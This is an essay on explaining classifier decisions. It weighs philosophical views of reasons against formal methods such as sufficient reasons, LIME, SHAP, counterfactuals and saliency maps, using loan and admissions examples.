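Even if Dancy is right about reasons, a rule may still exist. The bank could write, "Count a debt in favour of applicants who have no other record and have missed no payments, and against everyone else." The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that generalists use this possibility to argue that reasons can depend on context in a regular way. A neural network could learn such a pattern, so treating debt differently in different files doesn't by itself prove that a classifier is arbitrary.

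A classifier's weights fix a decision for every possible applicant, so in one sense every classifier follows a rule. But a complete list of which facts go with which verdicts is not yet a principle. According to the encyclopedia, both sides generally agree on this about morality, partly because such a list would include irrelevant facts and explain nothing. The same objection can be made to SmartCredit's weights.

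### What a particularist can still demand

Particularists and generalists agree that two cases which deserve different verdicts must differ in some relevant way, but they disagree about what the judge has to say about that difference. Dancy suggests that a generalist might demand a principle that distinguishes the cases, while a particularist might demand only some reason for treating them differently. Some philosophers would not even require the judge to know what the difference is.

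The officer therefore owes Ines an explanation of what set Farah apart, but not a rule for all future applicants. If he also approves Tomas and can't name a relevant difference between Tomas and Ines, a particularist can call him inconsistent too.

This standard is easy to abuse, because any two applicants differ in something, and an officer who wants to help a friend can always find a detail to cite. Dancy takes this worry about special pleading seriously, but his remedy is to look again, as hard as one can, at the reasons in the case, and he admits that this can fail. It also doesn't help Ines much, because she can't tell how hard the officer looked. She would learn more if someone checked whether the detail he cited ever helped an applicant who was not his friend. The officer could answer that the detail mattered only in this case, but if he said that every time, nobody could check his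 reasons.

A consistency audit can allow for the particularist's point if the auditor chooses comparisons carefully. If two files differ only in the applicant's name, and the name has no bearing on the loan, different decisions are a fault on either view. If debt counts differently in two files that also differ in many other ways, the auditor has reason to investigate, but the difference may be justified. Formal theories of precedent are stricter, requiring a decider to reach the same outcome in any case at least as strong as an earlier one.

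### Are people any easier to understand?

Demanding that classifiers keep to their stated reasons may seem unfair if people don't keep to theirs. Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, calls this the equal opacity argument. Its defenders say that people often don't know what determined their decisions and make up sensible reasons afterwards, and that because we accept such reasons from people, we should accept similar ones from machines. Zerilli's parity argument rests partly on this comparison.

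Some of the evidence comes from experiments on "choice blindness". In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair they found more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the person had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed the switch straight away in about 13% of these trials, and the figure was still only 26% when it included people who said later that they had suspected something. In the other trials, people explained a choice they had not made, and some mentioned details, such as earrings, that only the rejected face had.

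The philosopher Cameron Buckner cites a later paper by the same group and, as Peters reports, concludes that an unbiased assessment would give people and deep neural networks similar scores for transparency. That is a broad conclusion to draw from these experiments, because choosing between two strangers' faces takes little reasoning, and a loan officer who applies written criteria can check her notes. Peters also objects to a step in the wider argument, where Zerilli and his co-authors go from showing that people are frequently wrong about their motives to concluding that human decisions are never more transparent than those of algorithms.

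### Living up to a stated reason

Peters bases his main reply on what people do after they give a reason. He draws on philosophers' accounts of "mindshaping", in which people who report their own beliefs or reasons also commit themselves to thinking and acting accordingly. In his example, a recruiter says that she rejected an applicant for lack of work experience. If she soon makes decisions that don't fit this reason, without any new evidence, her colleagues will criticise her for inconsistency. A particularist colleague would first ask how the later applicants differed, but would also criticise her if she had no answer.

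Because people expect such criticism, they tend to bring their later decisions into line with the reasons they gave. A reason that was inaccurate when the recruiter gave it can therefore become accurate afterwards. Peters accepts that this doesn't change what caused the first decision. If the recruiter rejected the first applicant because of his age, following her stated reason in later cases doesn't help him.

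An explanation method such as LIME has no comparable effect on a classifier, because it fits a simpler model to the classifier's outputs without changing the classifier. Peters gives an example, much like Zerilli's risk model, in which an explanation program cites a prisoner's age when the system relied on ethnicity, which is correlated with age in the records. Until a programmer corrected them, the explanations would keep failing for prisoners who don't fit the correlation. By contrast, a parole officer who gave the same false reason could start to decide by age. The case is less clear for a language model that writes out its reasons before it decides, because what it has written becomes part of its input.

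*The Case Against Explainability* argues that in law, having to give reasons restrains officials' judgment by slowing them down and making them worry about their reputation and about review by others. A prediction algorithm does not use the explanation that someone attaches to its output, so the explanation cannot restrain it. The explanation might influence the people who design or run the system, but according to the paper, this effect is probably small.

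Peters adds that an expert's decision may rest on good reasons even if the expert can't explain it. Doctors learn the grounds for a diagnosis explicitly, then practise until they no longer have to think about them, and may eventually forget them. He grants that people can absorb prejudices in the same way.

### How strong is the evidence?

The most direct evidence for self-regulation comes from follow-ups to the choice-blindness experiments. Peters reports that when participants chose again between the same faces, they kept selecting the one they had given reasons for, although they had originally rejected it. Strandberg and colleagues (2018) asked people to rate a political statement and then misled some of them about which side they had taken. Many didn't notice and defended the opposite of their original view. The shift in their views was still there a week later, especially among those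 who had given reasons for the new position.

These studies show that people stick to a position they have defended. They are weaker evidence that people apply a stated reason to new cases, because participants faced the same photographs or the same political issue again. Stronger evidence would be that someone who said she liked a face for its earrings also favoured earrings among new faces. Participants also stuck to choices they had never made, so self-regulation can make people more predictable by committing them to a mistake.

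Peters also argues that because accusations of inconsistency are fairly rare, people must usually follow the reasons they give. But someone has to compare several decisions before making such an accusation, and in ordinary life Ines would never see Tomas's file. The argument is more convincing for courts, where decisions are public and lawyers search old opinions for contradictions.

*Empty Reasons?* (Stiglitz, 2021) measured the effect of requiring officials to give reasons, using an American government contracting programme for small businesses owned by disadvantaged people. From March 2011, officials who awarded a contract worth more than 20 million dollars without competition had to justify the decision publicly, while smaller contracts remained exempt. The requirement reduced the probability of an award without competition by 35 to 50 percentage points. Agencies also made fewer large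 awards, and firms with tribal connections became less likely to win one. Because the study compared contracts that required a justification with contracts that didn't, it doesn't show whether the reason given for one contract governed the next.

The evidence therefore supports a limited version of Peters's claim. People adjust their behavior to fit what they have said, but nobody knows how reliably loan officers or recruiters do so. Peters knew of no study that compared how well human reasons and AI explanations predict later decisions.

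### Making a classifier fit its explanations

Engineers could supply the feedback that explanation methods lack. If the bank's letters cite debt, but tests show that its classifier relies on postcodes, the bank can retrain the classifier. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) describes one way to do this, which is to penalise a network during training for sensitivity to inputs that people have marked as irrelevant.

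Peters thinks that forcing a classifier to follow its explanations would often defeat the purpose of using it. Institutions choose opaque systems for their accuracy, which he assumes depends on their complexity, so a system that had to follow a simple explanation would be less accurate. If the explanation fully determined the decisions, the bank could apply it directly and would not need the classifier.

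That argument is strongest against a complete fit. It depends on a link between accuracy and opacity, which Peters grants for the sake of argument. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin disputes the link, and it doesn't hold in the bank's case, because the small network and the written rule make the same decisions. A bank with a larger network could settle for a partial fit, requiring that postcodes never affect a decision and that more debt never improves a score, and leaving the rest to training. The debt requirement would disadvantage Farah if her file recorded only what she owes, but not if it also recorded her repayments.

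Constraining a classifier in this way would answer the part of Peters's objection that concerns prediction. Applicants could rely on the bank's stated reasons in later cases, possibly more than on an officer's, since an officer might favour friends. But the classifier would not be regulating itself, because the bank's staff would have noticed the mismatch, decided that the letters ought to be true, and changed the system. Peters compares a single person with a single machine, and he allows that people and interpretable models together might achieve something like human self-regulation.

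The commitment would then belong to the bank, which also sent the letter. Peters worries that applicants will miss this. They are used to people who try to act consistently with the reasons they give, and may trust a machine's explanation for the same reason. He recommends telling applicants that the explanation doesn't influence the system, but warns that this could also make them distrust accurate systems. A bank that retrains its classifier could tell applicants something more reassuring, if it keeps comparing new decisions with the reasons in its letters.

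## What are the reasons when the decision boundary is written out?

The bank's written rule explains why it refused Ines and every other applicant it turned down, but most classifiers have no such rule. For some of them, a program can derive a formula equivalent to the classifier, and anyone can then use it to calculate which facts about a person were enough to settle the decision. In *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, Darwiche and Hirth (2020) call such sets of facts reasons and prove several theorems about them, including one that connects reasons with consistency.

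### Turning a classifier into a formula

The theory covers classifiers whose features are all yes-or-no questions. In Darwiche and Hirth's main example, a college asks four things about each applicant: whether she passed the entrance exam (E), whether this is her first application (F), whether she has a high grade average (G), and whether she has work experience (W). The college's classifier is a Bayesian network, which reaches its decisions by calculating probabilities. Four yes-or-no answers allow only 16 different applicants, and a program can translate, or compile, the network into a formula that gives the same decision on all of them:

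- admit if E and (not F or G or W)

Everyone has to pass the exam. First-time applicants also need high grades or work experience, while people who have applied before need nothing more.

A neural network can be translated in the same way if its inputs and the outputs of its neurons are all 0 or 1. *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks* (Shi, Shih and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a neuron that outputs 1 when 1.15 × A + 0.95 × B − 1.05 × C is at least 0.52. If C is 0, either A or B is enough. If C is 1, A alone gives 0.10 and B alone gives −0.10, so the neuron needs both. Its formula is therefore "(not C and (A or B)) or (C and A and B)". Connecting the neurons' formulas the way the network connects the neurons gives a formula for the whole network.

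### Why the college admitted Greg and Susan

Greg and Susan are Darwiche and Hirth's applicants, and Omar is an invented addition.

| Applicant | Passed exam (E) | First application (F) | High grades (G) | Work experience (W) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greg | yes | no | no | yes | admit |
| Susan | yes | yes | yes | no | admit |
| Omar | yes | yes | no | no | refuse |

An implicant of a decision is a set of answers that guarantees it, whatever the other answers are. For example, passing the exam, having applied before and having high grades together guarantee admission. The grades are superfluous, because the other two answers are enough. A prime implicant is an implicant with no superfluous answers. Admission has three: passing the exam and having applied before, passing the exam and having high grades, and passing the exam and having work experience. Refusal has two: failing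 the exam, and applying for the first time without high grades or work experience.

A sufficient reason for a decision about a particular person is a prime implicant that is true of that person. Greg's grades are low, so E with G isn't true of him, but the other two are. One sufficient reason for his admission is that he passed the exam and had applied before, and another is that he passed the exam and has work experience. Both conditions in each pair are necessary, because the college refused Omar even though he passed the exam, and it admits nobody who hasn't passed. Susan is a first-time applicant with no work experience, so her only sufficient reason is that she passed the exam and has high grades.

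The complete reason joins all the sufficient reasons for a decision with "or". Greg's is "E and (not F or W)", and Susan's is "E and G". The college made the same decision about both of them, but they share no sufficient reason.

A reason with nothing superfluous in it can still be long. If Omar had also failed the exam, his refusal would have had two sufficient reasons. One would have been that failure alone, and the other would have been the combination of his first application, his grades and his lack of work experience.

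A characteristic is necessary for a decision if it appears in every sufficient reason for it. Passing the exam is necessary for Greg's admission, but his work experience is not, since he would be admitted without it because he has applied before. Reversing one necessary characteristic and nothing else always reverses the decision, but reversing two may not. Suppose an office accepts a form if the signature is genuine and two registers agree on whether the person is married. For someone listed as married in both, all three facts are necessary. If one register mistakenly lists the person as unmarried, the office rejects the form, but if both do, they agree again and the office accepts it for a different reason.

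Darwiche and Hirth use the word "because" only when a decision has a single sufficient reason, which they then call the necessary reason. The college admitted Susan because she passed the exam and has high grades. It also admitted Greg, but they would not say it did so because of his work experience, since his admission has more than one sufficient reason. Darwiche and Ji (2022), in *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations*, use "necessary reason" differently, for a minimal set of characteristics whose loss would reverse the decision. Greg has two of these, because the college would refuse him if he had failed the exam, or if he were a first-time applicant without work experience. Other researchers call these sets contrastive explanations, and they call sufficient reasons abductive explanations.

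### What follows from a shared reason

One sufficient reason for Greg's admission is that he passed the exam and has work experience. By definition, the college then admits everyone with those two characteristics, whatever else is true of them. If another applicant, Mira, has both, the college admits Mira too. The same argument works in general and proves Darwiche and Hirth's theorem that if two decisions by a classifier share a sufficient reason, they are the same decision. The converse is false, since Greg and Susan receive the same decision without sharing a sufficient reason.

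An auditor can use the theorem to catch a false explanation. If the college told both Greg and Omar that their exam results were sufficient for its decision, at least one explanation would be false, because the same fact cannot be sufficient for opposite decisions. A sufficient reason is a stricter commitment than the one Schauer described, because nothing can outweigh it. The theorem assumes that nobody retrained the classifier between the two decisions. Like Hare's demand for consistency, it doesn't show that a reason is a good one.

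For the bank's classifier, which uses exact figures, the guarantee covers very few people. Ines's debt of 15,000 euros is not a sufficient reason for her refusal, because the bank approved Jonas with the same debt. Her income of 40,000 isn't one either, since the bank would have lent to her with less debt. Only the two figures together determine the decision, so her sufficient reason applies only to people with exactly the same income and debt. She would learn much more from the bank's written rule. Darwiche and Ji reduce this problem for decision trees, which sort cases through a series of tests. If a tree compares a number only with 0.6, 1.5 and 1.7, it treats 0.7 and 1.4 alike, so a reason can cite the range between two thresholds.

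### Finding bias in an unbiased decision

Darwiche and Hirth's second classifier adds a rich hometown (R) as another route to admission:

- admit if E and (not F or G or W or R)

Susan comes from a rich hometown (R), so she now has two sufficient reasons: her exam (E) with her grades (G), and her exam with her hometown. Her complete reason is "E and (G or R)". If the college reran the classifier with a different hometown in her file, the classifier would still admit her on her exam and grades. Darwiche and Hirth call a decision biased if changing only protected features, such as gender or ethnicity, could reverse it. They treat hometown as protected, and Susan's admission is unbiased by their definition.

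The classifier is still biased, and Susan's complete reason proves it. Because E with R is a sufficient reason, R is not superfluous in it. There must therefore be someone who passed the exam whom the college would admit with a rich hometown but refuse without one. Omar is such a person. An auditor could discover the bias from Susan's complete reason without seeing Omar's file, whereas changing the hometown in Susan's file would not reveal it.

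Changing one feature at a time can even miss bias in the decision under test. Another of Darwiche and Hirth's classifiers admits applicants with high grades who also passed the exam, are male or come from a rich hometown. Bob has high grades, failed the exam, and is a man from a rich hometown. He is still admitted if an auditor changes only his sex or only his hometown, but he is refused if she changes both. His sufficient reasons reveal the bias because each contains a protected feature. Darwiche and Hirth prove that a decision is biased exactly when every sufficient reason for it contains at least one protected feature.

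A single complete reason won't always expose a biased classifier. If an applicant failed the exam, the hometown classifier refuses her for that reason alone, so the complete reason doesn't mention her hometown. The college could also ask which school an applicant attended instead of where she grew up. If rich children went to particular schools, its decisions might hardly change, but no reason would mention a hometown.

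### The cost of writing the boundary out

Compiling even a single neuron with yes-or-no inputs is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. Shi and colleagues compiled a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones in images of 256 black or white pixels. The network was right 98.74% of the time, and it compiled into a circuit (a formula drawn as a diagram) with 5,900 nodes. They also trained single neurons on all 256 pixels for the same task. With weights rounded to two digits, the neurons still classified about 98.6% of test images correctly, but with five digits the compiler ran out of memory in all ten attempts. According to *Logic for Explainable AI* (2023), the technique has handled networks with hundreds of inputs, but SmartCredit has far more inputs than that.

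Given a suitable circuit, Darwiche and Hirth's method finds the complete reason quickly, in time proportional to the circuit's size. Suppose a shop delivers a parcel if it is heavy and the van is free, or if it is light and the bicycle is free. Today the parcel is heavy, and both the van and the bicycle are free. The method first adds the combination that works whatever the parcel weighs, "van and bicycle". It then deletes everything that isn't true today, which removes the option for light parcels. This leaves "(heavy and van) or (van and bicycle)", the complete reason for the delivery.

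However, the result may be too long to read. A formula in *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021) implies that one decision by a tree with 63 features can have more than 430,000 sufficient reasons, even though the tree tests at most six features in any case. The number grows so fast because several of these tests may not matter to the outcome, and each can add alternatives that combine with all the others. An applicant who received just one of these reasons would learn very little about the rest.

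Picking the shortest sufficient reason isn't always practical either. For a decision tree, a program can easily find a sufficient reason by leaving out one feature at a time and putting it back if the guarantee fails. But *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022) proves that no fast method finds the shortest one unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, report that the same task is even harder for neural networks. It would probably remain hard even for a computer that could solve every NP problem instantly.

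Bassan and colleagues also describe the common criticism that sufficient reasons are too rigid. They must hold for every combination of the remaining features, however unlikely, so they can become very long. Many researchers now accept a set of features that preserves the decision with a chosen probability, such as 95%. This can shorten the reasons, but finding one with no superfluous features becomes NP-hard even for decision trees. The shared-reason theorem also no longer holds, because two applicants could share a 95% reason and still receive opposite decisions.

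### Reasons for larger networks

Researchers who study larger networks usually skip the compilation and work on one case at a time. They use a verifier, a program that tries to prove facts about a network, to check whether changing a feature could alter the decision. If the verifier proves that it couldn't, they leave that feature free to vary and go on to the next. The features they cannot free make up the reason.

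De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, tested this approach on image classifiers with up to 230,000 activations, the units that make a network hard to verify. On the largest network, the standard procedure took almost four hours for each handwritten digit and over seven hours for each colour photograph. Their version cut the time for a digit to about 74 minutes, but the average reason still contained 457 of the image's 784 pixels. The verifier's check was inconclusive for 249 of those, so they may not belong in the reason. These averages come from only three images.

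*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) saves time by using cautious estimates to free many pixels at once. For one network that recognises traffic signs, it found reasons averaging 322 pixels in 7.4 seconds, while an earlier method took 185 seconds and needed 338 pixels. For another network, its reasons were slightly longer, at 333 pixels against 313. It also produced the first such explanations for a ResNet, a deeper type of image network. Because the estimates are cautious, a reason may still contain pixels that a more exact verifier could remove. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) describes verification as still limited for state-of-the-art models.

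These solvers also give a weaker guarantee than Darwiche and Hirth's method. They allow the free pixels to change only slightly, by at most a quarter of the range from black to white in De Palma and colleagues' tests on digits. Two images could therefore share all the pixels in a reason but differ more strongly elsewhere and get different classes. The shared-reason theorem holds only among images that stay within the tested range. For models that nobody can compile, Darwiche and Hirth view methods such as LIME as approximating sufficient reasons, without a guarantee.

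### An older idea of a reason

Hill and Poggiolesi (2025), in *Explaining with Reasons*, connect the theory to a philosophical tradition that began with Aristotle and continued with Leibniz, Bolzano and Frege. These philosophers were interested in explanations that give the reasons a conclusion is true, as some proofs in mathematics do. Poggiolesi had already turned the idea into a system of logical rules. Hill and Poggiolesi prove that these rules, applied to a classifier's formula, produce the sufficient reasons that Darwiche and Hirth defined.

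The rules break a true statement into simpler truths that account for it and set aside false alternatives. If Jane has a niece, the reason may be that her sister has a daughter, provided that her brother has none. Similarly, the rules give two reasons for Greg's admission, his exam combined with his earlier application and his exam combined with his work experience. They set aside high grades because he lacks them.

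A theory with such different origins leads to the same sets of facts, which is good evidence for Darwiche and Hirth's definition. But both theories explain only why a statement is true, in this case that Greg satisfies the college's formula. A theorem in geometry also has reasons in Bolzano's sense, although nobody decided that it should be true. So the reasons why something is true need not be anyone's reasons for doing something.

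### Does the classifier rely on its sufficient reasons?

Suppose one program checks the exam first and then earlier applications. It admits Greg without checking his work experience. Another program checks work experience second, and admits him without checking whether he had applied before. Both implement the same formula, so Greg has the same two sufficient reasons under either program. For Baum and colleagues, however, a system's motivating reasons must be information that contributed to its output, and Greg's work experience contributed nothing in the first program. Sufficient reasons are derived from the function, so they may include information the system did not use.

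Susan, by contrast, has only one sufficient reason. A program that admitted her without checking both her exam and her grades would also admit someone the formula refuses, so any program that follows the formula must use both facts. The same holds for every necessary characteristic, such as Greg's exam result. If the college wants to tell applicants what its system relied on, necessary characteristics are the safest ones to cite.

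Darwiche and Hirth's theory uses only the formula, so it cannot distinguish two networks that make identical decisions. The method that Hornischer and Leitgeb propose could in principle do so, because it calculates a list of numbers for each neuron.

A system may have to use a fact that no one thinks favours its decision. Shi and colleagues found an image of a zero in which three white pixels were a sufficient reason for the network's classification. When they set the other 253 pixels to make the image look like a one, the network still classified it as a zero. Those three pixels completely explain the output, but no person would offer them as a reason to read the image as a zero. Graff would say that the network doesn't regard them as a reason either.

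In the college's case the facts do look like reasons, because people can see why a college would care about exams and grades. The formula still leaves out part of what a human admissions officer could explain. She might count Susan's exam result as a point in her favour, or she might treat the exam as a condition that applicants must meet before their grades count. In Dancy's terms, the exam result is a reason on the first view and an enabling condition on the second. Both views lead to the same formula, and the sufficient reason lists the exam and the grades in the same way.

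## What do common explanation methods report?

A program can find a sufficient reason only if it has the classifier's formula or a verifier that can prove facts about the classifier. The best-known explanation methods need neither, because they feed the classifier made-up cases and record the outputs. They therefore also work on systems too large to compile. Applicants who receive the result may take it for the reason they were refused, but what it describes depends on the method.

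### LIME: a simple model of one neighbourhood

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which stands for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". It relies on the idea that even a very irregular boundary may look almost straight close to a single case. The program works in four steps:

1. It makes many altered copies of the case, for example by deleting random words from a text or greying out patches of a photograph.
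2. It runs the classifier on each copy and records the output.
3. It gives each copy a weight, which is larger the closer the copy is to the original.
4. It fits a simple formula to these outputs, usually a weighted sum of a few features.

LIME picks the simple formula g that minimises L(f, g, π) + Ω(g). L measures how badly g matches the classifier f on altered copies of the input, weighted by their closeness π to the original, and Ω penalises complexity in g.

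It is hard to tell from the eight numbers in the bank's small network that debt counts twice as much as income. A program that varies Ines's income and debt slightly makes this clear, because it finds that the output rises by 0.6 for each extra thousand euros of income and falls by 1.2 for each extra thousand of debt. But this result holds only for inputs close to Ines's. If the network ignored debt for everyone who earns more than 80,000 euros, these two weights would not show it.

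LIME therefore summarises the network's behaviour by describing how the output changes when the features of one case change a little. The summary has a causal basis, because the program alters the inputs and measures the effect, but each weight averages over many alterations. The summary doesn't show that the network treated debt as a point against Ines, which is what Graff would require of a motivating reason.

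Ribeiro and colleagues tested faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches what determined the output. They trained classifiers of book and DVD reviews that used at most ten words for any review, so that they knew which words mattered. LIME found more than 90% of these words on average. In another experiment, they deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. Of 27 graduate students who saw ten of its predictions, 10 trusted it. After seeing which parts of the photographs LIME highlighted, only 3 trusted it, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible clue rose from 12 to 25.

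These results are good, but the review classifiers were simple enough to understand without LIME, and the wolf classifier had one obvious fault. LIME also samples the altered copies at random. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) showed that this sampling makes the explanation uncertain, so a second run may give somewhat different weights.

### SHAP: dividing up the output

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, based SHAP on the Shapley value, a method from game theory that divides a team's earnings among its members according to how much each one adds. SHAP divides a classifier's output among its features in the same way. To calculate the output without a feature, the program fills in values for that feature from a comparison group.

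Suppose the comparison group is the six applicants from the bank's training examples, and the output is 1 for approval and 0 for refusal. The bank approves three of the six, so the average output is 0.5. If the program changes all six incomes to Ines's 40 but keeps their debts the same, the bank still approves three. It also approves three if the program changes only their debts, to her 15. If the program changes both, the bank approves nobody.

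The credit depends on the order. If income comes first, it changes nothing, and debt then lowers the average by 0.5. If debt comes first, it changes nothing, and income is responsible for the whole drop. SHAP averages the two orders, so income and debt each get −0.25. For any number of features n, the formula is:

- φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

Here φᵢ is feature i's share, S is a set of other features, |S| is its size, and v(S) is the average output when the features in S take the applicant's values. The sum runs over every possible S, and the first bracket is the proportion of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

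Lundberg and Lee proved that, among explanations that add up a share for each feature, only Shapley values have three properties. The shares add up exactly to the output, a missing feature gets a share of zero, and a feature's share never falls when the classifier changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination of features. LIME's usual settings don't guarantee all three. The number of combinations doubles with each new feature, so programs estimate Shapley values from samples. They often assume that features are independent, which can produce impossible combinations, such as a 19-year-old with 30 years of work experience.

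The theorem doesn't determine which comparison group to use. The table shows SHAP values for the bank's score (0.1 × income − 0.2 × debt − 2), not its decision, calculated with two different comparison groups.

| Comparison group | Group's average score | Share of income | Share of debt | Ines's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved applicants (A, B, C) | 1.23 | −1.23 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Refused applicants (D, E, F) | −0.87 | +0.07 | −0.20 | −1.00 |

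Ines's income is the main point against her when she is compared with the approved applicants, but it counts slightly in her favour when she is compared with the refused ones. The classifier and her file are the same in both rows. SHAP measures how far each feature moved the classifier's output for her from a group's average, so it is also a summary of behaviour, more like a breakdown than a reason. A negative share for income doesn't mean that earning more would hurt her.

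Explanations are easiest to interpret when each feature affects the model's output separately. Jessica Hullman, reporting on a talk by the computer scientist Ulrike von Luxburg, explains that SHAP provably describes such models correctly. In a deep network, thousands of features can affect one another's influence, and the share of the output that SHAP assigns to each one then averages over so many combinations that it may mean very little.

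### Counterfactuals: what would have changed the result

In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed telling people what would have led to a different decision. In their example, a loan applicant learns that the lender refused her because she earned £30,000 and would have offered her the loan if she had earned £45,000.

A program searches for an altered case x′ that minimizes λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′). The first term measures how far the output f(x′) is from the desired output y′, and the second measures how far the altered case is from the real case x. The program keeps raising λ, which gives the first term more weight, until the output is close enough to y′.

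The result depends on how the program measures distance. Ines could get her loan with 5,000 euros less debt or 10,000 more income. If every euro counts equally, the change in debt is smaller. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by the amount that feature typically varies between people, measured by its median absolute deviation. Among the six applicants, that is 7,000 euros for income and 2,500 for debt, which makes the distance about 1.4 for income and 2 for debt. The program would now tell Ines only about her income, although either change would get her the loan.

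Wachter and colleagues tested counterfactual explanations on a small network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam score. With a plain measure of distance, one student's counterfactual raised their earlier grade average from 2.7 to 8.4, which is impossible. Their preferred measure gave realistic changes. For the two Black students in their examples, the smallest change included becoming white, which showed that the network depended on race, but the counterfactuals for the three white students left race out even though the network was the same. A counterfactual that leaves out a protected feature is therefore not evidence that the feature was irrelevant.

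Of the three methods, this one comes closest to reporting a cause, because it identifies a fact on which the output actually depended. But it reports only one such dependence, and a cause can be a bad reason. For example, a student's race could cause a classifier to predict a low grade for her, but it would not justify that prediction.

### Does the explanation depend on the model?

Explanation methods for image classifiers produce saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that supposedly mattered. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether these maps depend on the classifier at all. In one test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer. This destroys what the network has learned, so a faithful map should change. In the other, they trained a network to memorise shuffled labels for the training images and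 compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

Plain gradients and GradCAM passed a test in which the classifier's weights were randomised. Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM produced almost the same maps afterwards as before. Their maps looked much like those of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without using the classifier. A third group, including Integrated Gradients, gave mixed results. A bird was still recognisable in their maps, but the signs that separate evidence for a class from evidence against it were scrambled.

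Later studies weakened some of these conclusions. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome depends on the task, and that guided backpropagation passes a modified version of the test. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) reports that Integrated Gradients passes when the comparison keeps the signs of the attributions, and argues that a method can fail even if its explanations depend on the model. In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), explanations from a version of SHAP for neural networks also changed when the model's weights were randomized.

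Researchers still use the test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to a new image classifier, and the maps changed greatly when the classifier's weights were randomized. This shows that the maps depend on the weights, but they could still highlight the wrong regions. The paper therefore goes too far in taking the result as a sign that the highlighted regions are the ones the model uses.

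### When methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who use explanation methods at work. Of them, 22 almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had seen the methods disagree. One interviewee described a loan refusal where one method showed a bankruptcy contributing to the refusal and another showed it weighing against refusal.

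The researchers then compared six methods, including LIME and SHAP, on four datasets. For a neural network trained on seven facts about criminal defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the facts in roughly opposite orders. For a classifier of news articles, most pairs put the same word in the same position for fewer than one in ten of the top 11 words. LIME and SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 on patches of a photograph, while Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which score single pixels, had a correlation of 0.001. When the researchers showed practitioners conflicting explanations, in 86% of responses the practitioners used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or said they didn't know what to do.

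Some of this disagreement is harmless, because the methods measure different things. In the bank's formula, a thousand euros of debt counts twice as much as a thousand euros of income, so a method that reports weights puts debt first. SHAP puts income first when it compares Ines with the approved applicants. Both rankings are accurate, but a data scientist who only wants to know what mattered most has no way to choose between them. An operator can also deliberately make such explanations misleading.

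### What SHAP cannot tell an applicant

Suppose a score depends only on how long people have been in their jobs. If the average score is 5 and Ines's score is also 5, SHAP must give her years in the job a share of zero, because there is no difference between her score and the average to explain. Yet one more year in the job might raise her score sharply, lower it, or leave it unchanged.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a general limit on methods that assign each feature a share of the output, in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. Their theorem covers SHAP, Integrated Gradients and any other method whose shares add up to the output's difference from a baseline and which scores each feature's effect separately when the model simply adds those effects together. For model classes as flexible as ordinary neural networks, these shares alone can't tell anyone, reliably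 better than guessing, whether raising a feature would raise the output or whether the feature matters at all near the case being explained. This is because, for any share and any behaviour near the case, some model has both. Linear models are an exception, since anyone who knows a feature's average can work back from its share to its weight.

To test whether the worst-case theorem's limits appear in practice, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and checked the explanations of 20 cases per network. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every test. Simpler methods, including LIME, sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images.

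Their remedy is to query the classifier directly. About 20,000 queries are enough to test whether a 5% change in any of ten features moves the output by more than 1%. This test catches over 90% of sensitive models without false alarms, provided the output cannot jump suddenly. If Ines wants to know whether a smaller debt would help, the bank can rerun her file with one.

SHAP can also conflict with the logical theory of reasons. Suppose a car insurer's classifier puts customers into price bands. Everyone with a flat-rate plan goes into band 2. Among the others, low-mileage drivers go into band 1 and high-mileage drivers into band 5. Lena has the plan and drives very little. Her plan alone is sufficient to put her in band 2, and her mileage is irrelevant.

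If all four kinds of customer are equally common, the average band is 2.5. It is 2 among customers with the plan and 1.5 among low-mileage drivers. SHAP therefore gives the plan ½ × (2 − 2.5) + ½ × (2 − 1.5) = 0, and mileage ½ × (1.5 − 2.5) + ½ × (2 − 2) = −0.5. It attributes the whole difference from the average to mileage, even though the plan alone determined the band.

Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, argue that Shapley values can mislead people about which features matter, using examples such as a decision tree with four yes-or-no features, three of which form the only sufficient reason for the decision. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) showed that relevant features can get a value of zero while irrelevant ones get nonzero values. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proved that such misrankings occur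 for yes-or-no functions with any number of variables. These results concern exact Shapley values, so better estimates would not prevent the misrankings.

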